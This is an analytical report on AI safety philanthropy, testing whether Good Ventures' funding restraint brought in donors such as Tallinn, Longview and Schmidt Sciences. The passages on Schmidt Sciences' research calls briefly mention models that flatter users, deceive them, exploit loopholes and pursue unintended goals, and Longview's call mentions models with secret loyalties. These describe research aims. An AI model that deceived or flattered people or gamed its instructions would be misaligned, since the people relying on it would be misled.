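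These grants fit the gap that Coefficient Giving described when it reported that Good Ventures would not fund some conservative groups, but they don't prove that Good Ventures had turned down these recipients. Moskovitz contributed to about 70 of the roughly 115 grants in the 2026 main round, including $480,000 for PauseAI Global and $785,000 for the Foundation for American Innovation. His absence from a grant doesn't show that he refused to fund the group, either. For example, Tallinn alone supported the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research group that Open Philanthropy had funded for years.

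Tallinn's remarks about money suggest a general shortage and don't mention Good Ventures' choices. When he explained the matching pledges in 2025, he wrote that the fund's money was "getting ridiculously contested" and that he wanted applicants to raise money more widely. *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) lists the fund's recommendations beyond what he was willing to pay for, so that other donors could take them up. His limits thus left openings for new donors, much as Good Ventures' limits had.

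This only partly supports the underfunding claim. A reader asked Tallinn whether he had a plan for giving away his money before advanced AI arrived, and he said he did not. He wrote that even if he knew money would stop mattering in two years, it was "not obvious at all what to spend it on." Many good applicants can compete for $35 million, but a donor might still struggle to give away ten times that amount quickly.

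### The dispute over reduced grants

Open Philanthropy gave less to the anonymous grantee with the $200,000 speculation grant because of Tallinn's money. The case became public when a commenter accused Open Philanthropy of promising a grant and then cutting it after learning of the other award. The grantee corrected the order of events, which showed that Open Philanthropy had broken no promise, and the commenter apologized.

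The grantee still thought the outcome was unfair because Open Philanthropy now had $200,000 to spend on other projects it liked, while the Survival and Flourishing Fund got no money back for its own priorities. The two funders had not discussed the matter. The fund's grant was also partly unrestricted, so the grantee could have used some of it for other work, but admitted not having made this clear enough to Open Philanthropy.

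An Open Philanthropy employee replied that they could not identify the project and asked for details. They agreed that it was generally bad for a funder to promise a grant and then cut it by the full amount of another funder's gift. A researcher whose own grant had been reduced in a similar way thought the reduction was extremely reasonable, because he was raising a fixed salary and had no use for more. But he worried that if such reductions became a habit, grantees would have a reason to hide other income, and other funders would avoid any project that Open Philanthropy might support.

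Someone who had served as a recommender for the Survival and Flourishing Fund proposed a compromise. Each funder would decide how much the project should have in total and pay half that amount. If one favored a budget of $400,000 and the other $600,000, they would pay $200,000 and $300,000.

Dollar-for-dollar reductions also give a second funder a reason to specialize. If Tallinn expects Open Philanthropy to subtract his gift from its own, he can add more by supporting groups it will never fund. Specializing for this reason would support only the weak claim. Two reported cases are too few to show that such reductions were common, and neither Tallinn nor the fund is known to have described specializing as a strategy.

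### A donor who would have come anyway

Tallinn's entry into the field fails the timing test, and the growth in his giving through 2024 followed the price of ether more closely than it followed Good Ventures' decisions. He also fails the motive test, since he has not named Good Ventures' restraint as a reason for giving. The destination test gives a mixed result. His money reached campaigners and conservative groups of the kind that Good Ventures was reluctant to fund, but much of it went to organizations that both funders supported.

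The strong claim is therefore very probably false for Tallinn. The weak claim is plausible for part of his giving, especially from 2024 onward, though his own views and the S-process would have led him to fund many of the same groups whatever Good Ventures did.

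## Longview Philanthropy and the donors it advises

Tallinn decided for himself that AI was dangerous and backed his own system for choosing grants. Other wealthy people rely on a donor adviser, an organization that teaches them about a field, finds projects and suggests which ones to support. Longview Philanthropy does this for people worried about AI, nuclear weapons and biological threats. Its work suggests another possible explanation for why new donors arrived. Someone may have recruited them, regardless of how much the dominant funder was holding back.

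### Recommending money and controlling it

Longview Philanthropy's *Grantmaking* describes how Longview recommends grants. Staff draw up a long list of projects and investigate the most promising, asking among other things what would happen if Longview did not recommend the grant. If at least two of them think a project is exceptional, they send donors a written report with numerical predictions and the best case against the grant. A donor who approves pays the grantee from a foundation or a donor-advised fund, an account that holds irrevocable charitable gifts and pays them out later on the donor's advice.

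Longview also runs its own funds, and its staff decide how to spend them. If Longview recommends that a donor give $1 million to an AI safety research lab, the donor can refuse and spend the money elsewhere. If the donor has already put the $1 million into a Longview fund, the staff can give it to the lab without the donor's approval. Longview counts both kinds of money when it reports how much it has "directed."

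### From one crypto investor to a large donor base

Natalie Cargill, a barrister, founded Longview in 2018 as Effective Giving UK. One of its early clients was Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX. Karnofsky (2019) wrote in *Co-funding Partnership with Ben Delo* that the group was Delo's first contact with effective altruism and helped him settle on the long-term future as his main cause. Longview then brought him to the dominant funder, Open Philanthropy, by arranging for him to give about $5 million a year for it to allocate, partly to AI safety.

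Open Philanthropy dropped the plan after prosecutors charged Delo, and it never received any of his money. It had already told a few grantees that he would cover part of their grants, so Moskovitz and Tuna paid those grants in full. In this case the dominant funder covered a shortfall left by another donor, which is the reverse of the restraint hypothesis.

Few of Longview's other clients are publicly known. The profile *Longview Philanthropy* names Justin Rockefeller, Martin Crowley, Tom Crowley, Likith Govindaiah and Rafael Albert among the people who pay Longview's running costs, which allows it to advise donors for free. Longview's *About* page lists Louis Salkind, president of the Bright Horizon Foundation, and the investor Luke Ding on its advisory board. Neither role shows that a person gives to AI safety on Longview's advice.

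Longview has moved steadily toward very rich donors. It opened the Emerging Challenges Fund to the public in August 2022, and more than 2,000 people contributed. In 2026 Longview decided to close the fund, explaining in Longview Philanthropy's *Emerging Challenges Fund* that its comparative advantage was in advising major donors. Its private Frontier AI Fund began in December 2024 and seeks donors giving more than $100,000. In its first nine months, the private fund paid out about three times as much as the public fund did in four years. Longview also has funds for nuclear weapons policy and digital minds.

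Longview's staff also grew quickly, from four grantmakers in early 2025 to ten by January 2026, six of them working on AI. By late 2026 it had ten people in AI grantmaking and nine in its advisory department, which builds relationships with donors.

### What the totals count

Longview directed more than $60 million in 2025, over twice its 2024 figure. A running total on its website rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million by June 2026.

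| Amount | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than $3.5 million | August 2022 to 2026 | Grants from the Emerging Challenges Fund for AI, biological and nuclear risks |
| $20 million raised, $11.1 million granted | December 2024 to September 2025 | The Frontier AI Fund, which supported 18 organizations |
| More than $60 million | 2025 | Money directed through advice and Longview's own funds, in all its causes |
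| $89 million, then $266 million | End of 2025, then June 2026 | A running total of money directed, with no clear starting date or split by cause |

The Frontier AI Fund figures come from Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*. The fund's grants equaled less than a fifth of the money Longview directed in 2025, so donors probably approved most of that money grant by grant. The split is uncertain because Longview's other funds also made payments.

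The running total is harder to interpret. If Longview directed a little under $30 million in 2024 and a little over $60 million in 2025, almost none of the $89 million is left for the six years before. Longview may have counted only some of its grants, or its website may have been out of date at the end of 2025. If the website was out of date, part of the apparent growth in 2026 happened in 2025.

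The published total rose by $177 million in about six months, nearly three times what Longview directed in all of 2025. Doubling that gives roughly $350 million for 2026, but one or two very large gifts could have produced much of the increase and might not recur. Some of the money went to causes other than AI.

### The dominant funder paid for recruitment

Open Philanthropy was one of Longview's main backers. In December 2023 it recommended four grants worth about $4 million for Longview's running costs. *Longview Philanthropy — General Support (October 2024)* records another $15.2 million for the same purpose, which Open Philanthropy later raised to $16 million. Smaller grants paid for projects such as AI policy work at the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and $595,000 went to sharing information about effective giving. Open Philanthropy's listed grants to Longview total about $22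 million.

In its October 2025 appeal for more funders, Coefficient Giving offered to connect people giving at least $250,000 a year with pooled funds, and named Longview's as an example.

These grants look more like crowding in than restraint, because the dominant funder was paying for fundraisers to look for donors. About $20 million of the money was for running costs. If it helped Longview bring in a ninth of the $177 million added to the running total in early 2026, from donors who would otherwise have given nothing to reduce catastrophic risks, it raised about as much for that work as it cost. Nobody outside Longview can check whether this happened, and other donors also paid for its staff.

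Longview's growth in 2025 came after both Good Ventures' withdrawal from several areas in 2024 and the $16 million grant of October 2024, so its timing fits both the restraint hypothesis and the recruitment explanation. Part of the growth may have had neither cause, since Longview spent much of 2025 with donors and potential donors who were already convinced of the risks and wanted help giving better, faster or more.

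### How Longview used the gaps

Longview Philanthropy uses the dominant funder's limits to attract money. In early 2025 it began offering its best AI grant recommendations to people giving more than $100,000 a year. It promised to look for projects that "the largest donors are unlikely to fully fund," projects that needed donors from a particular country or industry, and groups that would benefit from more varied supporters. Longview said such gaps could make a new donor's gift several times as valuable as more money from existing donors.

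This is the most direct evidence so far that restraint affected where other people's money went. But Longview offered the service to people who "already understand the case for AI risk philanthropy." It used the gaps to help people already interested in the field choose projects, and perhaps to persuade them to give more.

Longview called educating and advising new major donors its core focus. It offered them private teaching, meetings with experts and other philanthropists, and help with the paperwork of giving, and it often had to start by explaining AI, biological or nuclear risks. It also hosted sessions for a group of finance professionals in December 2024 and for employees of a technology company in February 2025. If someone learns about AI risk at one of these events and then gives, Longview has recruited a new donor, even if it later steers the gift to a group that Good Ventures won't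 fund.

The chance to make a gift worth several times as much could still sway someone undecided between AI safety and another cause. The University of Chicago experiment gives some reason for doubt, since its wealthy potential donors responded more to signs of quality than to the price of giving. A promise that each dollar will go further works much like a price cut, whereas a trusted adviser's help is closer to a sign of quality.

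### Coefficient Giving becomes an adviser

Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, was itself slow to recruit other donors. When Karnofsky announced the partnership with Delo, he wrote that such arrangements were rare for Open Philanthropy and not a major priority, though it hoped to work with many donors eventually. Coefficient Giving (2025) dates its serious work with other funders to 2024, when it launched a fund of more than $125 million to reduce lead poisoning. Over the following year it created a formal partnerships team, which was advising more than 20 AI safety donors by October 2025.

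The team lists possible grants for donors who want to choose for themselves. It runs learning sessions for donors entering a field, and helps with legal structures, vetting grantees and making payments. Donors who don't want to choose can give to one of Coefficient Giving's funds, each of which pools money from several people for a single cause. In AI safety, the team has mostly advised donors separately, because policy groups benefit from having supporters of their own.

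Coefficient Giving directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024, roughly 15% of everything it directed that year. It put the 2025 figure at more than $200 million, or roughly 20%. The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health, so these totals are weak evidence about funding for AI safety.

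In late 2024, Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote that in the past year alone Open Philanthropy had helped move tens of millions of dollars from other funders to groups working on global catastrophic risks. Some of it went to organizations that Good Ventures had recently stopped funding. The figure covers biological risks as well as AI, and he did not say how much the donors would have given without that help.

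A critic replied that about 95% of the giving Open Philanthropy influenced still came from Good Ventures, and that outside donors turned down most of the grants referred to them. Muehlhauser rejected the 95% figure, especially for his own team. The critic was discounting gifts that other people had helped bring about, which explains part of the gap between that estimate and the 15% for 2024. Muehlhauser had also written that the other funders declined most recommendations, but he added that the grantees often got funded anyway, because a group needs only one or two donors to agree.

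Open Philanthropy's restraint may have brought in some donors indirectly, by giving its staff a reason to recruit them. Muehlhauser explained that Open Philanthropy often declined work it thought was good because it was not the right funder, and that this was why staff spent so much time helping other philanthropies. If Good Ventures had been willing to fund everything the staff liked, they would have had less reason to look for other donors.

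But Coefficient Giving wanted to recruit other donors before the 2024 withdrawals. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a research center on philanthropy, that she had always intended the research to serve many donors, but that early on the team was busy building its capacity to give away her and Moskovitz's money. It could take on more clients as the couple approached the rate of giving needed to spend down their fortune. On this account, Coefficient Giving started recruiting in earnest as its main donors gave faster, rather than during their period of greatest restraint.

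Coefficient Giving's explanation of why rich people don't give more is also some evidence against crowding out. One of the most common reasons that came up in its conversations with donors was that they weren't confident they could find outstanding opportunities. Advice can solve that problem whether or not Good Ventures leaves a funding gap. Coefficient Giving had an interest in reporting this because it was trying to attract donors, but the free advice that it and Longview offer would make little sense if donors were only waiting for the largest funder to step aside.

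### How independent is advised money?

A new donor can bring money, judgment or both. If a lab received $500,000 each from a Longview client, a Coefficient Giving client and Good Ventures, it would have three funders. But if both clients simply accepted their advisers' reports, only two teams would have examined the lab. If Longview's team had also relied on Coefficient Giving's opinion, the number of independent assessments would be closer to one.

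Both advisers grew out of effective altruism and recruit from the same small field, and the dominant funder has paid a substantial part of Longview's running costs. Aidan O'Gara, one of Longview's two AI grantmakers in early 2025, had worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI and at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Open Philanthropy had funded both organizations. People with similar training and friends may overlook the same projects or make the same forecasting mistakes, even when they investigate each grant separately.

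Coefficient Giving nevertheless describes Longview as independent, and Longview appears to set its own priorities. In 2026, its *Request for proposals on extreme power concentration* invited applications for work to stop a small group from using AI to gain lasting control over everyone else. It listed twelve priority areas, from detecting AI models with secret loyalties to preventing the misuse of autonomous weapons. Longview expected typical grants of $100,000 to $2 million a year. It would not need to search for projects this way if it only passed on Coefficient Giving's recommendations.

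The donors exercise some judgment too. If they decline most of the dominant funder's recommendations, they are not simply approving whatever they receive. But they are mainly free to reject proposals from a list that someone else wrote, and they may never consider a project missing from it. Muehlhauser also described Good Ventures as among the most open and flexible of the AI funders his organization advised. Other donors have their own restrictions, so they may not fund what Good Ventures leaves out.

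Money in the Frontier AI Fund is less independent of Longview but possibly more independent of Good Ventures. Contributors give up the right to approve each grant, so Longview can act on its own view. Longview sends the fund's reports to donors privately, partly so that it can support confidential or riskier projects. This privacy makes it hard for outsiders to compare the fund's choices with the dominant funder's.

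### Recruited donors, redirected money

The timing test cannot show whether restraint drew in Longview's donors, because the withdrawals and the expansion of recruiting came so close together. The evidence on motive is more about Longview, which openly looks for gaps that the largest funders leave, than about its donors. Delo, the one early client whose reasons are public, spoke instead of protecting future generations. The destination test most clearly supports the restraint hypothesis, since some outside money went, on Open Philanthropy's advice, to groups that Good Ventures had dropped, and Longview's criteria favor similar work.

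The weak claim is therefore probably true for a meaningful part of the money, but Longview's records are private, so the size of that part is not publicly known. The strong claim has much less support. From what is known, these donors mostly came to AI safety through teaching, introductions and advice. The dominant funder paid for some of this, and it could have paid for all of it while also giving more to AI safety directly.

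## Work that Good Ventures dropped or was slow to fund

Areas that lost or lacked their main funder are a clearer test of restraint than Longview's growth. Good Ventures left several areas in 2024, and Open Philanthropy has admitted that it was slow to fund technical safety research. If restraint draws in donors, new money should have reached those areas soon afterward. This is the closest thing to a natural experiment, but interest in AI was also rising quickly in those years, and neither organization published a list of the grants affected.

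### The 2024 withdrawals

In mid-2024 Good Ventures announced that it would leave a handful of "sub-causes" and would not, by default, enter new causes in the near term. The sub-causes it was leaving made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking and less than 10% of any one focus area. It explained that its leaders lacked the time and energy to engage with so many kinds of work. It expected to leave significant opportunities unfunded, and hoped other donors would fund some of them and broaden support for these fields.

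These percentages suggest that AI safety lost at most roughly $17 million a year, a tenth of what Open Philanthropy granted for technical safety, security and field-building in 2024 ($168 million). The actual loss may be much smaller, but this estimate excludes anything Good Ventures might have given to causes it had not yet entered.

Moskovitz gave fuller reasons in the public discussion that followed. He said he was short of attention, energy and political influence, not money, and no longer wanted to answer for grants he didn't believe in. One example was research on digital minds, meaning AI systems that might be conscious. He thought the work had value, but feared it would make people think AI safety was mainly about machines becoming conscious. He wanted other funders to pay for such work and help defend it. A replacement donor therefore had to be willing to face controversy as well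 as provide money.

Berger wrote that the withdrawals led Open Philanthropy to start investing in advice for other philanthropists sooner than planned, so Good Ventures' restraint sped up the later effort to recruit other donors.

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours and evaluated applications for the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2024, gives the fullest public list of affected areas in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI* (2025). He describes the following gaps, using his own categories.

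| Area | Examples | Good Ventures' position in early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Foundation for American Innovation | Had stopped funding many of them |
| Issues beyond keeping AI under control | Digital sentience, regulation of explosive growth | Had stopped |
| The rationalist community | LessWrong (a forum on reasoning and AI risk), MIRI | Had stopped |
| High school outreach | Non-Trivial | Had stopped |
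| Think tanks outside the US, probably more than 20 | CeSIA in France | Gave many of them little or nothing, because they did not want to seem influenced by an American organization |
| Technical safety nonprofits | FAR AI | Funded them, but probably too little |

Some of these gaps soon narrowed. On October 1, 2025, Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was open to funding work on digital minds and would consider a wider range of right-of-center AI policy work case by case. Its restraint on digital minds therefore lasted about 15 months.

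### How much of the gap other donors filled

Todd guessed that many groups in these areas had access to only about 25% of the philanthropic money for AI safety. He estimated that, as a result, they faced a funding standard 1.5 to 3 times higher in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2024 round.

Those guesses allow a rough estimate of the replacement rate. Suppose a group would raise $1 million if every funder were open to it, $750,000 from Good Ventures and $250,000 from others. Suppose also that each doubling of its income does the same amount of extra good, so halving its income doubles the value of the next dollar. A standard 1.5 times as high then implies an income of about $670,000, and one three times as high implies about $330,000. To reach those incomes without Good Ventures, other donors would have to add between $80,000 and $420,000 to their original $250,000. Dividing that by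 the $750,000 Good Ventures withheld gives a replacement rate between about 0.1 and 0.6.

This counts only money given to the dropped areas. Donors who gave more there may have given less to groups Good Ventures still supported, so the rate for AI safety as a whole could be lower, or even zero.

In 2024, the Survival and Flourishing Fund allocated over $19 million, just over a quarter more than the top of its $5 million to $15 million target. Todd saw this as a response to the gaps, but the fund exceeded the top of its forecast by larger margins in the next two years, by about three-quarters in 2025 and by more than 100% in 2026, when Moskovitz also contributed.

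One reader's response to Todd's article is better evidence of motive. The reader wrote that the article had convinced them to sell $200,000 more of their OpenAI shares than they otherwise would have, so that they could donate quickly. Few donors have so clearly given these gaps as a reason for a gift.

Other gaps stayed open after the 2024 round. Todd reported a $1 million gap at Non-Trivial and a major shortfall at Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs LessWrong. Small donors could do little to fill gaps of that size. Manifund, an online grants platform, gives experts budgets to grant at their discretion. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 of these grants totaling $5.1 million, an average of about $15,000. MIRI fared better, with $1.6 million recommended through the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025.

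Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, argued that the withdrawals would drive other donors away. He believed the kind of unusual work Good Ventures was dropping had helped attract Tallinn and two cryptocurrency founders, Jed McCaleb and Vitalik Buterin. If he is right, Good Ventures had been attracting other donors by funding this work, and the replacement rate could turn negative in the long run. Tallinn's history only partly supports this. He was interested in AI safety before Open Philanthropy existed, so its grants can't have brought him in, though the rationalist community may have.

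### Digital minds

In the online discussion *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, a staff member of the research group Rethink Priorities estimated that Good Ventures' withdrawal had cost the group significant funding for digital sentience. The group had replaced some of the money but had no long-term commitments. Its insect welfare research, which Good Ventures had also dropped, was more secure because the Navigation Fund, McCaleb's foundation, had promised to sustain it through 2026.

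In May 2025 Longview Philanthropy, the Navigation Fund and Macroscopic Ventures, a Swiss nonprofit, launched the Digital Sentience Consortium. It offered research fellowships, career-transition fellowships and grants for applied projects. The research fellowships paid one to two years' salary, according to Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience*.

The consortium meets the tests of timing and destination, since it launched almost a year after Good Ventures had declined to enter the area and about four months before Good Ventures changed its mind. The evidence suggests that the motive was more interest in the subject than Good Ventures' restraint. In the announcement, *Digital sentience funding opportunities*, the organizer said they had thought for years that the area was seriously overlooked. They also cited growing scientific interest and the 22 pages on possible moral status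 in Anthropic's documentation for its Claude 4 models.

The consortium did not fund every good proposal. Longview Philanthropy later sought donors for about $2.5 million of vetted, unfunded projects that were ready to start, according to a copy of its appeal in the grants directory Granted AI. In its 2026 *Request for Proposals*, Longview's staff judged that research on whether AI systems have the features associated with sentience was at least ten times smaller than it should be.

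The funders of digital minds work have kept changing. The Navigation Fund has passed its digital sentience work to the Astera Institute, and EA Funds expects to make a few grants in the area, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Good Ventures had no established program on digital minds before 2024, so there is no earlier budget from which to calculate how much of its funding other donors replaced. The case supports the weak claim, because other donors paid for work that Good Ventures had declined. It supports the strong claim less, because Longview and Macroscopic were already giving to reduce risks from AI.

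### Too little money or too few projects?

People close to the funding of right-leaning AI policy groups disagree about whether money was scarce. Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy team, acknowledged in late 2024 that Good Ventures did not think it was the right funder for some kinds of right-of-center advocacy, but he denied that this was holding the work back. He said other donors had millions of dollars available for it, perhaps tens of millions, and that his team had searched for years and found only a few projects that seemed likely enough to reduce catastrophic risks.

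Habryka replied that Good Ventures' limits gave founders a strong reason not to work with the political right. The funding policy could then have caused a shortage of proposals, because people who expected the largest funder to turn them down would do something else. Habryka, who had estimated that Good Ventures accounted for about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, thought other donors declined too many referrals to make up for the loss. He also suspected that Muehlhauser's team did not know most of the people who could do good work in this area.

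Muehlhauser answered that his team had consistently been able to help such work find funding. Good Ventures itself paid for plenty of work that involved Republicans, including fellowships run by Horizon, which places technology experts in government. He asked Habryka to send promising people to Open Philanthropy's open call for proposals.

When Muehlhauser disputed the 95% figure, Habryka offered to bet that Good Ventures' share in 2024 was above 90%, after adjusting for gifts that donors would have made anyway. He conceded that the share might be substantially lower in AI policy.

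Much of the 15% that other donors supplied that year probably went to fight lead poisoning. Open Philanthropy's *Our progress in 2024 and plans for 2025* says the organization's pooled lead fund raised $104 million to spend over four years, and Habryka estimates that about 80% of it came from donors other than Good Ventures. If Open Philanthropy counted the whole sum in 2024, the lead fund would account for most of the 15%, leaving only a few percentage points for all other causes, including AI.

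Open Philanthropy had earlier supported immigration work at the Niskanen Center, a centrist think tank with libertarian roots, and, in 2021, a criminal justice project at the American Conservative Union. These grants contradict some critics' stronger accusation that it refused to fund anything even close to right of center. However, one participant in the dispute searched the 2024 grants with the help of an AI model and found no comparable grant in the United States.

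Todd's estimate of a higher funding standard suggests money did matter, although it covers all the dropped areas together. Tallinn's grants suggest otherwise. He was willing to fund conservative groups, yet the $777,000 that the Foundation for American Innovation received in 2025 was a small part of a $35 million round. That fits Muehlhauser's view that good projects were scarce, though Tallinn's recommenders may have preferred other work. Todd and Muehlhauser could both be right if, for years, few people had started projects because they expected to be rejected. In that case, a new donor would have to help start organizations as well as fund existing ones, and replacing Good Ventures' funding would be slow.

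### Slow spending on technical research

Open Philanthropy funded technical safety research, but slowly. It committed roughly $50 million in 2024, which Berger admitted in hindsight was too slow. He blamed difficulty hiring qualified senior staff and disappointment with the results of earlier grants. A search for an outside senior specialist failed, and Peter Favaloro took over the portfolio in late 2024. Open Philanthropy then opened a call for proposals worth at least $40 million. Berger thought it had probably also been too slow to hire for AI information security, which includes protecting models from theft.

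The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making grants while Open Philanthropy was moving slowly. JueYan Zhang, who had worked in hedge funds, has run it since it began in September 2023, according to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*. The fund aims to act quickly on new opportunities in research, testing and governance. It reports in Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund* that it has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants.

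The fund began before the 2024 withdrawals and well before Berger's admission, so neither can explain why it started. Its donors may still have noticed that good research groups were struggling to find money. The fund's emphasis on speed would suit that problem, but also any fast-changing field.

The fund raised little compared with the spending that was delayed. If it raised its $30 million over about three years, it brought in roughly $10 million a year. Open Philanthropy's spending on technical research rose by about $110 million between 2024 and 2025. If Open Philanthropy could have made that increase a year earlier, the fund covered at most 9% of the shortfall. Using a lower estimate of the shortfall, the $40 million in the call for proposals, raises this to 25%. Both percentages are probably too high, because some of the fund's grants were for governance and some of its donors would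 have given anyway. Other donors also funded technical research, but they would have had to give another $30 million to $100 million a year to cover the rest.

### The appeal for more funders

The appeal *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, which Coefficient Giving published under its old name in October 2025, gave four reasons for new donors to enter the field:

- They could support good projects that Good Ventures chose not to fund.
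- They could give grantees, especially policy groups, a wider range of supporters.
- They could correct the dominant funder's blind spots and make bets it had missed.
- They could add to a total that was still too small for the size of the risk.

The last reason would apply even if AI safety had several large funders, but the other three depend on one funder supplying so much of the money. Those three also help explain why staff estimated that outside donors' giving options were worth two to five times as much as Good Ventures' last dollar.

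Part of that multiple can come from grantees limiting how much they accept from one source. If a policy group will take no more than half its income from Good Ventures, another donor's $100,000 lets Good Ventures give another $100,000. Coefficient Giving called this an implicit match. It had also occasionally offered formal one-to-one matches to encourage grantees to find other donors.

Good Ventures would probably have spent the second $100,000 on something else, so the good it would have done there has to be subtracted. Suppose the group does three times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' weakest AI safety grants. The outside donor's $100,000 then does three units of good. Good Ventures' $100,000 also does three units, but it would have done one elsewhere, so moving it gains two. The outside gift therefore produces five units in total, the top of Coefficient Giving's range. If the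 group were only as good as Good Ventures' weakest grants, the match would add nothing to the value of the outside gift.

An implicit match also fails if Good Ventures does not want to give the group more. It adds less if the new donor replaces another outside donor, because the group's income from other sources stays the same.

More than a year after the withdrawals, the grants that staff recommended were estimated to be two to five times as good as Good Ventures' own. This suggests that other donors were far from filling the gaps. If they had filled them quickly, the best remaining grants would have been little better than Good Ventures' own. But staff may have recommended few grants, and the estimate does not show how much money donors could have given before returns fell to Good Ventures' level.

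### Lightcone Commons

Habryka's efforts to recruit donors suggest that restraint can also keep money out of the field. He had helped create Lightspeed Grants, which ran alongside the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2023, to give funders besides Tallinn a way to support important work. He said he stopped this work largely because Open Philanthropy had cut its support for everything his organization did except LessWrong. Another participant in the discussion thought Tallinn was the natural funder for such a program, since it mainly served him. Moskovitz said he was sorry if Open Philanthropy had discouraged Habryka from seeking other funders. If Habryka's account is right, withholding a fairly small grant delayed a project that might have brought in much more money from other donors.

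He tried again in 2026 with a new platform. In *Lightcone Commons*, Habryka (2026) expected donors to give $15 million to $25 million in the first round, with further rounds every three months. Donors can choose projects themselves or follow evaluators they trust, using an approach based on Tallinn's S-process. No donor or evaluator can block another's grants, so the platform can support work that some of its funders dislike. It charges 5% on top of each grant, of which 2% pays the evaluators.

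Donors who want to fund the same project split the cost in proportion to their total giving in the round. Suppose one donor is giving $10 million and would give a project up to $150,000, while another is giving $5 million and would give it up to $100,000. They split the first $100,000 two to one, paying about $67,000 and $33,000, and the larger donor covers the remaining $50,000 alone. This gives each donor less reason to wait for the other to pay, which was the problem facing Alice and Bob in Karnofsky's example.

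Tallinn offered $10 million for the first round on condition that other funders gave at least as much. Moskovitz tentatively planned to give about $5 million. Two anonymous donors offered at least $5 million between them, the Long-Term Future Fund and the AI Risk Mitigation Fund about $2 million each, and two individuals about $300,000 together. Without Moskovitz, the others had offered about $9.3 million, just short of the $10 million Tallinn required. Moskovitz's participation may therefore have helped secure Tallinn's money, which would be a case of crowding in.

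Lightcone Commons has since decided its first round of grants. It arrived about two years after the withdrawals, and most of the money in its initial plan came from funders already active in AI safety. Only the two anonymous donors and the two individuals, who together offered just over a fifth of the total, could have been new to the field.

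## Schmidt Sciences and other independent foundations

Most of the donors described so far had ties to the dominant funder. Some took its advice, and others had long supported the same researchers. Foundations with fewer ties make a useful comparison, because their staff were less likely to know about Good Ventures' budget limits and excluded areas. If these foundations entered AI safety at the same time as better-connected donors, something other than the funder's restraint probably brought in both.

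### A science foundation's safety program

Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive, and Wendy Schmidt founded Schmidt Sciences in 2024 to support research in fields such as astrophysics, climate and AI. Schmidt Sciences' *New $10 Million AI Safety Science Program Launched for Foundational Research* (2025) announced 27 projects on testing large language models, the systems behind chatbots. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, provided computing power, and OpenAI gave researchers access to its models.

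The average grant was about $370,000, and much of the money went to university researchers. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI; Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, who sits on OpenAI's board; and Arvind Narayanan of Princeton, known for debunking exaggerated claims about AI. The program covered everyday errors and misuse as well as loss of control, so not all of its $10 million fits a narrow definition of AI safety.

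Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists 21 further projects, which probably won their awards in early 2026. The foundation has also joined shared efforts, including the Alignment Project, which the British government's AI Security Institute runs. The institute says the project has £27 million from governments, companies and philanthropists. The partners have not published how much each gave.

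The program's 2026 call for proposals, under the new name Science of Trustworthy AI, was more ambitious. Schmidt Sciences offered up to $1 million for smaller projects and $1 million to $5 million or more for larger ones, and preferred the larger. Griffin (2026) reports in *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research* that applicants could also request money for computing or time on the foundation's machines.

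The call had three aims. The first was to understand why models that behave well in training pursue unintended goals elsewhere, as when a model learns to win users' approval instead of helping them. The second was to develop tests that predict how models will behave in use, and training methods that change what models learn as well as their outputs. The third was to find ways to supervise groups of interacting AI systems and systems more capable than their human overseers.

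Schmidt Sciences ran two other calls for AI safety proposals in 2026, one on detecting deception inside AI models and one, with Google DeepMind and others, on interacting AI systems. By November 1 it had announced no winners from any of the three calls. Manifund estimates that the foundation will give $20 million to AI safety in 2026, but that figure is uncertain while the awards are unknown. The program's head, Michael Belinsky, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and Schmidt Sciences had not named a successor on its website by November.

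Safety is a small part of the foundation's work. Schmidt Sciences' *Bold science, deep and continuous collaborations* includes news of $26 million for climate research and $10 million for AI in the humanities, the latter equal to what the first 27 safety projects received. The foundation is also paying for a space telescope. Much of its AI work aims to speed up science or, like the AI2050 fellowships, to make AI broadly beneficial. An AI safety total should exclude all of this non-safety spending.

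### What Schmidt Sciences gave as its reasons

Belinsky called the science of AI safety "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government." He named no particular funder and blamed companies and governments as much as donors. The 2025 announcement added that university researchers lacked the resources to contribute. The 2026 call gave scientific reasons, namely that developers still can't predict how their models will behave in new conditions, and that models already in use flatter people, deceive them and exploit loopholes in their instructions.

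Restraint could have mattered indirectly, since Belinsky might not have described philanthropy as falling short if Good Ventures had been spending several times as much. But Schmidt Sciences sought larger projects in 2026, just as Coefficient Giving was rapidly increasing its AI safety spending. That timing is hard to reconcile with the idea that Schmidt Sciences was giving to make up for the dominant funder's caution.

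The timing is ambiguous. Schmidt Sciences announced its first projects about eight months after Good Ventures' 2024 withdrawals, but those withdrawals did not cover mainstream technical research. Open Philanthropy's slow spending on that research in 2024 fits better. Even if all of Schmidt Sciences' $10 million responded to that slow spending, it covered at most a quarter of the resulting shortfall.

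Eric Schmidt had also shown interest earlier. He invested in Anthropic's first funding round in 2021, alongside Tallinn and Moskovitz, according to a profile of the company on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site. He therefore had some contact with the dominant funder's circle, so Schmidt Sciences is only partly an outsider.

### The Navigation Fund's missing $20 million

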